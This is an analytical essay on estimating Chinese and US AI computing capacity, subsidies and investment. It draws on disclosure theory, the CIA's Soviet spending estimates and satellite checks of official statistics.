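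Satellite coverage is growing quickly. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) reports that the IEA now follows construction at 93 large AI data centres and found that their capacity had grown tenfold in two years. Epoch AI's database covered about 46% (range 30–79%) of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026. Most of its sites are in the United States, so a country total built from it would miss more of China's computing than America's.

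### Does ample electricity give China an advantage?

Some analysts argue that China will gain an advantage in AI because it can supply electricity to new data centres more easily than the United States can. Others reply that extra electricity is of little use without chips. Both arguments fit into one formula:

computing capacity = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per chip).

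China's computing capacity in 2026 is almost certainly limited by its supply of chips rather than electricity, so more power alone would not increase it. Moody's calls access to advanced hardware China's biggest constraint, and AI chips seem to account for only 10–20% of the country's data-centre capacity. The IEA forecasts that China will add 39 gigawatts by 2030. Even if its chips needed twice as much power as an H100 for the same computing, that would be enough for 11 million H100-equivalents, more than five times what China had at the end of 2025.

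Plentiful electricity makes inefficient chips more practical. A chip that matched an H100's performance but drew twice the power would use about 15,600 extra kilowatt-hours a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low US industrial price, the extra electricity would cost about $940 a year, compared with roughly $25,000 for the hardware. So a Chinese company can afford to run inefficient chips if it can get enough of them. For the same reason, cheap electricity, including any discount from a local government, saves little compared with the price of the chips.

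In the United States, a data centre takes one or two years to build, but in many places a grid connection can take five to ten. Some US developers are planning their own gas plants, whose electricity can cost about three times as much as the cheapest grid power. Paying that much makes sense only if waiting would cost more, so these plans are good evidence that power is delaying US projects. Despite the delays, the IEA expects the United States to add 48 gigawatts by 2030, more than China.

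China's electricity supply could become an advantage if its chip supply grew several times over while US developers were still waiting for grid connections. Until then, China's chip production and imports are much better evidence of its computing capacity than its new power stations are.

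## Subsidies and state ownership

Part of China's electricity advantage comes from subsidies. In late 2025, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were halving industrial power prices for AI data centres that used Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. The discount cut the price to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reported that the discount followed a ban on certain Nvidia chips, and that the ban had raised electricity costs at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

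Switching to Chinese chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's H20, reportedly increased data centres' power use by 30–50%. With electricity at half price, their power bills are still 25–35% lower than before. For a chip that uses as much electricity as an H100, the discount saves about 6,200 yuan (roughly $900) a year, which is enough to influence which chips a company buys but small compared with the price of the hardware. The discount also makes electricity use a worse indicator of AI capability, because power consumption rises with no gain in computing.

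### What each kind of support changes

The table shows the main effects of each form of support, compared with what the same companies would do without it.

| Support | Raises | Lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap electricity for Chinese chips | Electricity use, sales of Chinese chips | Serving cost |
| Vouchers for renting computing power | Cloud revenue, chips in use | What customers pay for chips |
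| Vouchers for tokens | Token counts, developers' revenue | What customers pay per token |
| Token loans | Token counts and revenue now | Token counts and revenue later, during repayment |
| State investment funds | Capex, research spending, losses a company can survive | Pressure to charge the full cost |
| Low-interest credit | Capex | Chip rents, which have to cover interest |
| Spending by state-owned telecom companies | Capex, suppliers' revenue, token counts | Chip rents, where the companies accept a loss |

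In August, Chen (2026) reported on Guangdong's first token loan in *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'*. The loan mostly changes when a customer buys tokens. The customer still has to repay the money, so only the interest saved is a subsidy. If a bank lends 1 million yuan for a year at 3% instead of 5%, the borrower saves 20,000 yuan, which is like a 2% discount.

Cheap credit matters more for chips, because the loans last longer. Cutting the interest rate on a four-year loan from 6% to 3% reduces the yearly payments by about 7%. But a low rate does not prove that the state helped. ByteDance borrowed cheaply in 2026, but a company that earns $20 billion in half a year would get a good rate without state help.

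Purchases by state-owned telecom companies can be very large. In April 2026 China Telecom's Ningxia branch began buying computing services and model access, priced in tokens, under framework agreements worth 17.4 billion yuan ($2.6 billion), according to 虎嗅网's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026). That is about a quarter of the annual recurring revenue of all China's AI models, which was about $10.7 billion according to a Rhodium Group figure reported in *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The effect in any single year is probably smaller, since a framework agreement usually sets a maximum and can run for several years. If China Telecom resells the service, the same tokens produce revenue twice, once for its supplier and once for China Telecom.

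State-owned companies can also distort chip rents. 虎嗅网 quotes a manager at a local state-owned company whose computing centre exists partly to attract businesses to the area. The company stepped in because private operators would not supply computing as cheaply as the local government wanted. It broke even on running costs but could not cover depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its equipment. Because the owner was willing to lose money, the centre's low rents are not evidence that owners had bought too many chips, as they would be in an ordinary market.

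### A voucher that pays half the bill

Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, issued detailed rules for token vouchers in October 2026. 紫牛新闻's *词元（Token）券来了！江苏印发支持人工智能创新发展有关实施方案* (2026) reported that the province and its cities will together refund up to 50% of what an organisation pays for AI computing, with a limit of 5 million yuan each. The organisation pays first, then applies for the refund with its contract, invoice, proof of payment and proof of use.

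A software company in Jiangsu that used 100 billion tokens a month at 2 yuan per million would have a monthly bill of 200,000 yuan. With the full refund, it would effectively pay 1 yuan per million tokens, while the developer would still receive 2 yuan. How much the refund raised the developer's revenue would depend on how many more tokens the company used at the lower price.

| Case | Tokens a month | Developer's revenue (yuan) | Company pays (yuan) | Government pays (yuan) |
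|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voucher | 100 billion | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Voucher, use unchanged | 100 billion | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Voucher, elasticity of −0.5 | 141 billion | 282,800 | 141,400 | 141,400 |
| Voucher, elasticity of −1 | 200 billion | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

An elasticity of −0.5 is only an assumption, but it fits Demirer and colleagues' view that total token use responds less than proportionally to price in the short run. In that case tokens and revenue both rise by 41%, although the company spends 29% less of its own money. In general, if the government refunds a share v of the bill and the elasticity is −e,

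tokens and revenue are multiplied by (1 − v)^(−e), and the customer's own spending by (1 − v)^(1 − e).

A voucher that covers half the price of tokens can make revenue weaker evidence of demand, because the company buying them decided only that they were worth the other half. The API price stays at 2 yuan, so it doesn't show the subsidy.

The 5 million yuan limit makes the effect much smaller for big customers, because the refund stops growing once the bill reaches 10 million yuan. A company that already spends 50 million yuan pays the full price for every extra token, so the voucher gives it money but hardly any reason to use more AI. Small companies have more reason to respond, but some can't apply. 虎嗅网 found that Wuhan's Jiang'an district requires applicants for computing vouchers to have at least 20 staff or 5 million yuan of revenue in the previous year, which excludes most teams of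 fewer than ten people.

Some schemes deduct the subsidy from the price at the point of sale. Beijing Daily reported that a platform in Beijing's Yanqing district, built on China Telecom's cloud, takes up to half off the price of 34 models this way. An analyst who collected prices there might attribute the low prices to the developers' efficiency instead of the subsidy.

Vouchers also reward use that nobody needs. 虎嗅网 reported that local audits had warned of companies inflating their token counts to claim subsidies. Suppose that a customer pays 200,000 yuan for tokens, secretly gets 150,000 back from the seller, and claims a subsidy of 100,000. The customer and the seller each make 50,000 yuan, even if the tokens are nonsense. Jiangsu's rules try to prevent this by subtracting discounts, rebates and refunds from the bill before calculating the subsidy.

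### How much of the money comes from the state

Computing vouchers are small compared with company investment, though they get a lot of attention in the Chinese press. Shanghai issues 600 million yuan of vouchers a year, and Guiyang is issuing 140 million, Wuhan 100 million, Jiang'an 20 million and Yangzhou 10 million. Together these come to 870 million yuan ($130 million), or about 0.1% of the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium expects 13 listed companies to invest in 2026. Chongqing also offers companies up to 10 million yuan for buying computing power, according to 华龙网's *买算力最高补贴1000万元 重庆出台20条措施支持词元驱动数据产业* (2026), and Hubei is raising its subsidy rate and extending its vouchers to models and tokens, Yicai reported. Even if the national total were ten times the 870 million yuan counted here, it would be about 1% of those companies' investment.

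Some gifts of tokens are worth very little. An innovation park in Wuhan gave an entrepreneur 200,000 free tokens with a cup of coffee. That many output tokens cost about 2 cents on ByteDance's cheapest model.

Free tokens can still affect a token count because tokens are so cheap. Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* reports that the University of Science and Technology of China, a public university, gives each student and staff member 100 million free tokens a day. If 10,000 of them used the full allowance, they would add 1 trillion tokens a day, or about 0.6% of China's official total in June.

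The state's role in building data centres is much bigger. The government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan (about $300 billion) in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Bank of America expects total Chinese AI infrastructure spending of $1.5 trillion over the same years, according to 中金在线's *美银：预计2026至2030年中国AI基础设施资本开支达1.5万亿美元* (2026), so the state's plan would be about 20% of that total. For 2026 alone, if the state spends 400 billion yuan on top of the 932 billion from Rhodium's 13 companies, its share would be 30%, or 22–26% with ByteDance's spending included.

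A state share of 20–30% therefore seems reasonable for 2026, although some spending may be counted in both totals and not everything in the state plan is for AI. The share was probably higher before private companies doubled their budgets. In mid-2025, Bank of America expected the government to provide up to 400 billion yuan of a total of up to 700 billion yuan that year.

Goldman Sachs argued in a June 2026 note, carried by Wallstreetcn, that US and Chinese capex are hard to compare. It noted that China had 60% as much data-centre capacity as the United States in mid-2025, although Chinese hyperscalers spent far less. Goldman attributed this to cheaper construction in China and to the government leading a large part of the investment. Both explanations are correct, but the 60% figure covers all data centres, and most of China's were not running AI chips.

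There is also evidence against a large hidden subsidy. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have negative cash flow, and Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, expects a shortage of finance to limit China more than a shortage of chips in the long run. If the government were quietly paying for most of the build-out, China's biggest technology companies would not be short of money.

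State investment funds are harder to measure. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion over about a decade, with 23% going to 1.4 million "AI-related" firms. That share would be $210 billion, or about $150,000 per firm. But the same researchers identified only a little over 9,000 AI firms from business registrations, so the $210 billion evidently includes investments in many companies that do something else. Adding it to the capex of model developers would be a serious mistake.

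Fundraising targets for China's government guidance funds, which invest alongside private money, are even less useful because they show only what the funds hope to raise. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* reports that there were more than 1,800 of these funds by the end of 2021. Their combined target was 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion).

The research is more informative about how state money affects private money. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds chose firms with weaker early performance, and that those firms then grew faster than firms with private backing. Among the 4,115 AI firms that had both kinds of investor, the government invested first in 71%. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as a good sign. If so, counting only the state's own money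 understates its influence. But the order of the investments doesn't rule out the possibility that governments picked firms that private investors would have backed later anyway. The data end in 2023, before most of the current boom.

Ownership of AI supercomputers is another possible measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies owned about 80% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025, and governments and universities about 15%. The United States had about 75% of the total, so its public share could be at most about 20%, even if every public machine in the world were American. China had about 15% of the total, so its public share could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

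The study also counts any company-owned machine as private unless a government provided more than a quarter of the funding, so a machine that the state-owned China Telecom paid for itself could count as private. The dataset covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and probably covers government ones better, so the true public share is likely to be lower. The largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

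### Idle data centres and the 71.4% figure

Local governments in China want data centres for growth and prestige as well as for computing, so they may build too many. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported utilisation of around 20–30%. A year later the industry ministry put utilisation at 71.4% for the country's computing facilities, according to Xinhua.

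It isn't clear what the 71.4% measures. A data centre with room for 1,000 AI chips might have 900 installed and 714 rented to customers. In an average hour, 500 might be working at 40% of their top speed, the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes for training. The operator could honestly report utilisation of 90%, 71.4%, 50% or 20%, depending on the definition. The ministry's figure also covers computing facilities that don't do AI. It isn't comparable with the 75% average for US hyperscale sites, which is the share of a site's grid connection in use.

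Still, utilisation could have risen a lot. If it went from 25% to 71.4% while AI computing capacity grew by 177%, the amount of computing in use grew about eightfold in a year. The official token count grew nearly sixfold, which is fairly close given how rough both figures are. The improvement in utilisation is probably exaggerated, though, because the 2025 reports concentrated on the new centres that were struggling.

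A country can also have idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese analysts who described a "compute shortage" and rising cloud prices in spring 2026, after the agent program OpenClaw became a craze. Customers wanted large clusters of modern chips close enough to answer quickly, but much of the state-backed building is far inland. By late July the poor south-western province of Guizhou had 50 key data centres, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026), and its AI capacity was about 8% of the national total. Remote sites are fine for training but worse for agents and chatbots, which need fast replies. Many local centres also use Chinese chips that don't work well with common AI software.

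Overbuilding was still a worry at the end of 2026. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reported that a Communist Party publication had warned in November about data centres without enough demand. Idle centres raise the figures for capex and official capacity without adding to what developers can train or serve.

The United States has idle chips too, but for a different reason. Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings for them.

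### Support in the United States

US governments help AI companies mainly by taxing them less. Since 2025, federal law has allowed a company to deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. For $100 of servers and a 21% tax rate, that cuts the first year's tax by $21 instead of $4.20. The company gives up the later deductions, so it gains only the value of getting the money early, about $2.30 at an interest rate of 7%. The subsidy is therefore worth only about 2% of the equipment's price, although the write-off makes cash flow look much better in a year of heavy spending.

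More than 30 US states offer data centres exemptions from sales tax. A gigawatt of AI capacity needs about $30 billion of computing hardware, so an exemption from a 6% tax saves about $1.8 billion, roughly 14 times the 870 million yuan of Chinese vouchers counted above. Virginia's exemption saved data-centre companies $928 million in the 2023 budget year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. These exemptions also lower recorded capex, because sales tax normally counts as part of the cost of equipment.

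The federal government also bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The stake matters for future US chip production but has little effect on current AI indicators, because Intel makes few of the chips that train and run leading models.

Defence contracts add to revenue directly. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if Anthropic had received the full $200 million in 2025, it would have been about 4% of the company's revenue that year. A contract is a subsidy only to the extent that the government pays more than the service is worth.

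Investors who fund losses have a far larger effect than any of these. In 2025 Anthropic's customers paid for about 36% of its spending, and investors or lenders paid for the rest. The customers' share was about 24% at MiniMax and 13% at Z.ai, so this support is common in both countries. The amounts are much larger in the United States, where OpenAI lost roughly $10–12 billion in a single quarter of 2025, around 80 to 90 times the Chinese voucher total.

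How a company's losses affect its prices depends on which activity loses money. Anthropic's cost of providing its service was just under 90% of its sales in the first half of 2025, so its customers as a group were covering that cost and investors were paying mostly for research. The research spending raised Anthropic's capability and its use of computing power without making its tokens artificially cheap. With free chatbots, by contrast, investors pay for the tokens, and the company's token count rises without matching revenue.

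Investors want a return and local officials want growth, but either group can stop paying. The revenue of China's AI models covers less than 8% of the listed companies' AI investment in 2026. Rhodium puts that revenue at $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together report. This implies about $107 billion for the two US companies, or 15% of the capex planned by the four largest US spenders. In both countries, AI investment far exceeds what AI customers pay, and profits from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services fill much of the gap.

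### The CIA's 1976 revision

Analysts have misjudged a rival's spending because they had the wrong prices. During the Cold War, the CIA estimated Soviet defence spending by multiplying the number of weapons, troops and other items by their estimated costs in rubles. Soviet planners set prices by decree and kept military ones secret, so the CIA had to derive many of them from US costs. In 1976 it concluded that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had assumed, and that each weapon therefore cost many more rubles. It raised its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence from 6–8% to 11–13%.

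The estimated size of the Soviet armed forces had barely changed. The higher figure meant that they were a heavier burden on the economy, but it was not evidence that they were stronger.

Some critics thought prices could not explain the whole change. The CIA had roughly doubled both its estimate of total military spending and the share of that spending that went on weapons, so its estimate of weapons spending had risen about fourfold. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* argued that the agency had quite possibly also underestimated the quantity or performance of the weapons. Later official estimates stayed high. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put military spending at 11–13% of the Soviet economy for the whole of 1967–77, and in 1986 US agencies put it at 15–17% for the early 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth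 Slows*. *Russian Military Budget Expenditures* points out that the CIA also seems to have overestimated the size of the Soviet economy, so even these shares may have been too low.

Price errors also distort estimates of AI chips, but in the opposite direction. The CIA had a fair idea of quantities, such as the number of Soviet tanks, and guessed prices, so doubling the assumed price doubled its estimate of spending. Analysts of AI often know the spending and guess the price, so doubling the assumed price halves their estimate of the number of chips. A direct count is safer in both cases. Epoch AI's estimate from customs records comes closest to one, and a mistake about Chinese prices would affect it much less.

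The comparison with the Soviet Union is a poor fit for most of China's AI industry. Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts, ByteDance borrows from banks that compete to lend to it, and Moonshot raised its prices when it had a better model to sell. The state doesn't set these companies' prices. The comparison fits better where the state is the buyer or owner, as with the computing centre that can't cover its depreciation, or electricity that costs half as much when it powers Chinese chips. Private developers use some government-backed sites too, and Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek all train models at one in Qingyang, Gansu, according to 虎嗅网.

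The state's share of investment limits how large the error can be. Suppose that 20–30% of Chinese AI spending is state-led, and that this part pays twice as much per chip as analysts assume. Their estimate of the chips bought would then be 11–18% too high, a much smaller error than the CIA's, which was close to a factor of two. Changes in market prices can cause larger errors than this. The rise in memory prices in 2026 increased the cost of the same US equipment by 18% to 52%, depending on the estimate.

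## What companies and governments choose to disclose

AI companies and governments decide which of their figures outsiders see, as Soviet planners did when they kept military prices secret. Anyone using those figures has to ask why the company or government published them and what is missing.

### What silence means

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but can't lie. Buyers should then assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best to print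 the true number, even when it is low.

Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a company selling shares that shows investors its audited accounts, a forecast and an impressive demonstration of its technology. Investors should also think about what the company could have shown them and didn't.

Treating nondisclosure as a sign of bad news works well for benchmark scores. Running a popular test costs a developer little, outsiders can repeat it on a released model, and everyone knows the developer could have run it. If a developer announces a model and leaves out a test that its rivals report, readers should assume the score was poor.

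It works less well when disclosure is costly. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some sellers will then stay silent. Suppose that each apple is worth $1, every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and revealing the number costs the seller $10. If sellers with fewer than t apples stay silent, an unlabelled box is worth t/2 on average, and buyers will pay that much for it. A seller with exactly t apples does equally well either way, so

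t − 10 = t/2,

which gives t = 20. One seller in five stays silent, and buyers pay $10 for an unlabelled box instead of nothing. Silence is still bad news, but not the worst possible news.

For a company, the main drawback of disclosure is often that it helps competitors. Anthropic redacted the prices it pays for chips from its prospectus, but that doesn't show that those prices are unusually high. The drawback may be greatest for the best developers, since a company with a better training method gives away more by describing it than a company with ordinary methods does. Some of the strongest laboratories are therefore probably among those that disclose little about training.

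Doubt about what the seller knows has a similar effect. If disclosure is free but buyers think there is a 50% chance that the seller has counted the apples, a seller who has counted fewer than about 41 will stay silent and pass as one who hasn't counted. An AI company can likewise leave out an awkward figure and let outsiders assume the company never calculated it.

People also tend to underestimate how bad undisclosed information is. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Outsiders who study AI rarely get that feedback, because the true size of a company's chip stock or training budget may never become public.

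### One company, several audiences

The buyers in Grossman's model all prefer more apples, but an AI company's audiences often want to see different things, so the company may need to look strong to some and weak to others.

A Chinese developer's silence about its Nvidia chips is almost useless as evidence of how many it has, because developers with few chips and developers with many both stay silent. A developer with few would rather not tell investors. Investors and customers would be glad to hear about a large stock, because the company could train better models and serve more requests, but disclosing it would lead US export-control officials to ask how the company got the chips.

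Investors influence what a company discloses most strongly just before it sells shares. According to Taboga, after Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, with annual recurring revenue of about $300 million. At that multiple of 100 times revenue, another $10 million of recurring revenue could add $1 billion to the valuation, so a company in that position has a strong reason to choose the most flattering definition of recurring revenue. A company facing regulators' questions about safety or market power may prefer to look smaller and less advanced.

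US companies have mixed motives too. Nvidia wants investors to believe that no Chinese chip is nearly as good as its own, but it has a better case for selling to China if officials believe that Chinese companies can manage without its chips. US developers want customers to believe that their models are far ahead of Chinese ones, but they can make a stronger case to Congress for faster permits and lighter rules if the lead looks narrow.

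Accusations between rivals need the same care. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. Training on Claude's answers would be distillation. Anthropic can see its own customers' traffic, but it also gains if officials and customers believe the charge. Taboga notes that Moonshot neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. This silence is weak evidence, because Moonshot has no easy way to prove that it didn't train on something. Grossman's reasoning would treat the silence as an admission, but it assumes a seller who can prove a claim, such as how many apples are in a box.

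Governments face the same conflict when they deal with rival states. China's government gains prestige and foreign customers if its AI industry looks advanced, but looking advanced also gives the US government more reason to tighten export controls. US officials can cite a Chinese advance to justify more spending, or a Chinese shortage to show that the controls are working.

The people reading the figures also have interests. Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, argues that observers' personal biases and organisational interests affect which indicators they find credible, so a country's political leaders and its intelligence agencies may draw different conclusions about the same rival.

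### Figures that are hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested a way to sort such evidence in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about bargaining between states. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that a *signal* is something a state can easily say, whether or not it is true. An *index* is a trait or action that is hard to fake, either because faking it would take too much or because it is so basic to what the state is.

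Most commercial indicators fall somewhere between the two. The table puts them roughly in order, with the easiest to fake first.

| Figure | How to make it look better | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Investment plan | Announce the upper end of the range | Very little until the accounts come out |
| Token count | Use a broad definition, or give tokens away | Very little without a standard definition |
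| Training cost | Count only the final run | Outsiders can check part of it if the weights are public |
| Share on a routing platform | Offer the model free for a while | Someone has to pay for the free tokens |
| API price | Sell below cost | The developer loses money on every sale |
| Audited revenue and capex | Choose favourable accounting methods | Auditors check the accounts, and fraud is a crime |
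| Data-centre power | Build before there are chips to install | Sites are expensive, and satellites can see them |
| Open-weight model's test scores | Tune the model for well-known tests | Anyone can run new tests on it |

The expense of faking a figure deters a company only if the company has to pay it. When a city refunds half the price of tokens, or an investor funds a free promotion, the developer can raise its token count with someone else's money. Even an indicator that nobody can fake, such as a large data centre, can be misleading evidence of capability, because an idle data centre doesn't train any models.

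Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions after K3's launch was fairly good evidence of a chip shortage, because turning away paying customers before a share sale would be expensive to do just for show. However, a short pause also advertises a product's popularity.

The timing of releases is harder to interpret. A few days after K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index. Some commentators suspected that US laboratories hold back finished models until a rival releases one. The timing fits, but Taboga found no public evidence confirming this.

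### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on. The company calculated a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure excluded earlier research and experiments, staff, and the later work on R1.

Because the $2 is an assumed market rent, a subsidy could have lowered what DeepSeek actually paid without changing this figure. Taboga also warns against attributing any reported training cost to a subsidy alone.

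Outsiders can check the hours. Training a model like V3 takes roughly

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

arithmetic operations. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 327 trillion operations a second per chip. An H800 can do three times as many at 16-bit precision, and six times as many at 8-bit, which DeepSeek used for much of the work. Chips in large training runs usually fall well short of their top speed, so the claimed hours are believable. The check does rely on DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens.

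The larger dispute was over what to compare the figure with. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Both numbers could be right, because the smaller one is the rent for about two months' use of 2,048 chips, and the larger one is the purchase price of a stock of servers that DeepSeek shared with its parent hedge fund. The larger figure is a better guide to what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek.

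The smaller figure for DeepSeek's V3 can be compared with the cost of other models' training runs. Taboga cites Stanford estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By these figures Llama cost 30 times as much as V3, but the two estimates put different prices on chip time. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours on H100s, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek used about one-eleventh of that chip time, which is an impressive saving but much smaller than the 30-fold difference in estimated cost.

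### What share prices add

The $5.576 million figure had been public for a month before markets reacted to it. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% between the close on 24 January and the close on 27 January, after early adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. Investors reacted immediately to K3, which was released on 16 July 2026. Taboga measured that reaction from 15 to 17 July.

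| Share or index | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not listed | −35.1% |

These are raw price changes, and Taboga doesn't try to isolate the effect of either release. The first window covers one trading day and the second covers two. Companies were reporting earnings during both, and the July window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news could have made a fall larger or smaller, so the effect of a release could have been smaller or larger than the fall itself.

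Comparing a company with its industry removes some of this noise. Nvidia fell 7.9 percentage points more than the SOX index after R1 but 1.2 points less after K3, so there is little sign that K3 made investors worry about Nvidia in particular. Z.ai's fall is too large to be explained by the general market. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 was released, and the company had no large shopping or games business to rely on, unlike Alibaba or Tencent.

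Part of the contrast between the two episodes comes from which companies were publicly traded. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in January 2026, so we can't know how far their shares would have fallen a year earlier. For OpenAI and Anthropic, Taboga had to use the prices of futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, which fell 5.0% and 1.8% respectively after K3. Possibly few people trade these contracts, which would make their prices less reliable.

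Share prices are harder for a developer to fake than its own announcements, because traders lose money when they are wrong. But share prices are forecasts of profit, and traders mostly work from the same public information as everyone else. Investors had learned from DeepSeek itself that its model was cheap to train, so the fall in Nvidia's share price was not independent evidence of this. Investors' fear that demand for chips would weaken also proved wrong, at least over the next year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

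The fall in Z.ai's share price did not change how capable its models were. Share prices can show which companies investors expect a new model to hurt, but they add almost nothing to a benchmark-based estimate of frontier capability.

### Legal duties to disclose

Grossman's theory assumes that sellers tell the truth. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that this assumption requires strong laws against fraud. Those laws cover some AI figures much better than others.

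A US registration statement, like Anthropic's, is among the most reliable sources, because investors can sue the company over an important false or misleading statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Auditors fully examine a listed company's annual accounts but give its quarterly ones only a lighter review. Forecasts are less reliable still, because US law shields listed companies from many lawsuits over them if the companies warn investors about the risks. The $515 billion that the four biggest US spenders had invested by the end of September 2026 is therefore much more reliable than the $720–740 billion they expected to invest over the whole year.

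Hong Kong requires companies on its main market to publish audited accounts every year and a report every half-year, but not quarterly reports. If Z.ai publishes only what the rules require, it may not release any accounts covering the months after June 2026 until the end of March 2027. Its revenue grew 132% in 2025, and at that rate it would rise by about half in six months. An analyst who used the June figure to compare Z.ai with Anthropic before the annual results came out would therefore probably be using a number that is much too low.

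The United States and China do not require most private companies to publish their accounts. Deceiving investors is still illegal, but a private company can publish nothing or only its most favorable figure. That is why outsiders know ByteDance's spending plans only from leaks, and why DeepSeek could publish the cost of one training run without disclosing its total spending.

Shareholders cannot sue a government over a wrong statistic. In China, the National Data Administration publishes the token counts and also promotes trade in tokens, which it calls "settlement units". The Jamestown Foundation expects the standards under discussion to become benchmarks for government purchasing and industry certification. It also reports that state-owned China Telecom, which sells tokens, has created an industry alliance that builds standards around itself. Organisations that gain from a large token market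 are therefore helping to decide how to count tokens. In the United States, companies decide for themselves how to count them.

### Checking official figures from space

Economists have checked official growth figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as a country's economy grows and is very hard for a government to manipulate. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%.

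Autocracies might produce more for each unit of light, so Martinez controlled for differences such as economic structure and access to electricity. He also checked whether the gap changed when governments had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier version of his paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections. This pattern is hard to explain by technology or geography, and is the best evidence that governments were adjusting the numbers.

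Democratic governments are also tempted to overstate growth. Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1% was associated with a later 0.5% rise in support for the government.

China's GDP figures have long had critics. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's work, mentions that Li Keqiang allegedly admitted the figures were unreliable. In 2007, before he became premier, Li reportedly told a US ambassador that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

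Researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of the error. In 2019 Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues used tax data to argue that official figures had overstated growth by nearly two percentage points a year since 2008. In 2017 Hunter Clark and colleagues had used night lights to argue that the official figures might be too low.

Physical evidence contains errors too, so it can't simply replace official figures. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) found that for countries with poor statistics, the best estimate of growth gives roughly equal weight to the official figure and the one predicted from night-time lights seen from space. If the government reports 8% and the prediction from lights is 5%, the estimate is about 6.5%.

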